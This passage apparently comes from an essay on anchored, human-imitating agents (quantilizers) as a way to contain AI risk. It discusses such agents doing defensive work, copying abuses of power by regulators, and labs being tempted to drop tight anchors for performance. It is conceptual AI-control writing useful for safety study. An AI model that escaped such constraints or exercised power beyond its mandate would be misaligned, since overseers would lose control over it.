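However, many defensive tasks are work that skilled people already do, such as inspecting data centres, tracing purchases of computer chips and repairing vulnerable software. An anchored agent could do this work faster and on a far larger scale. But if a defence depended on a weapon or scientific discovery beyond human reach, the anchor would restrict the search for it, just as it restricts dangerous plans.

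Shutting down somebody else's project is also an exercise of power. Most people would never attempt it, so a quantilizer anchored to the general public would hardly ever do it. Regulators and police officers do this routinely, and an agent anchored to them could too. But it would also copy, and perhaps multiply, any abuses of power in their record.

*Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum post by Michael Cohen, asks whether enough fast imitations of people could prevent anyone from building an unfriendly superhuman AI. Even if they could, he adds, someone would have to convince every serious laboratory to stop at imitation, which he considers neither trivial nor hopeless. Developers have already dropped KL penalties for modest performance gains, although few regarded the penalty as protection against catastrophe. An agreement to keep a much tighter anchor would require them to give up far more performance,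 and the temptation to break it would grow with the performance gap between anchored and unanchored systems.
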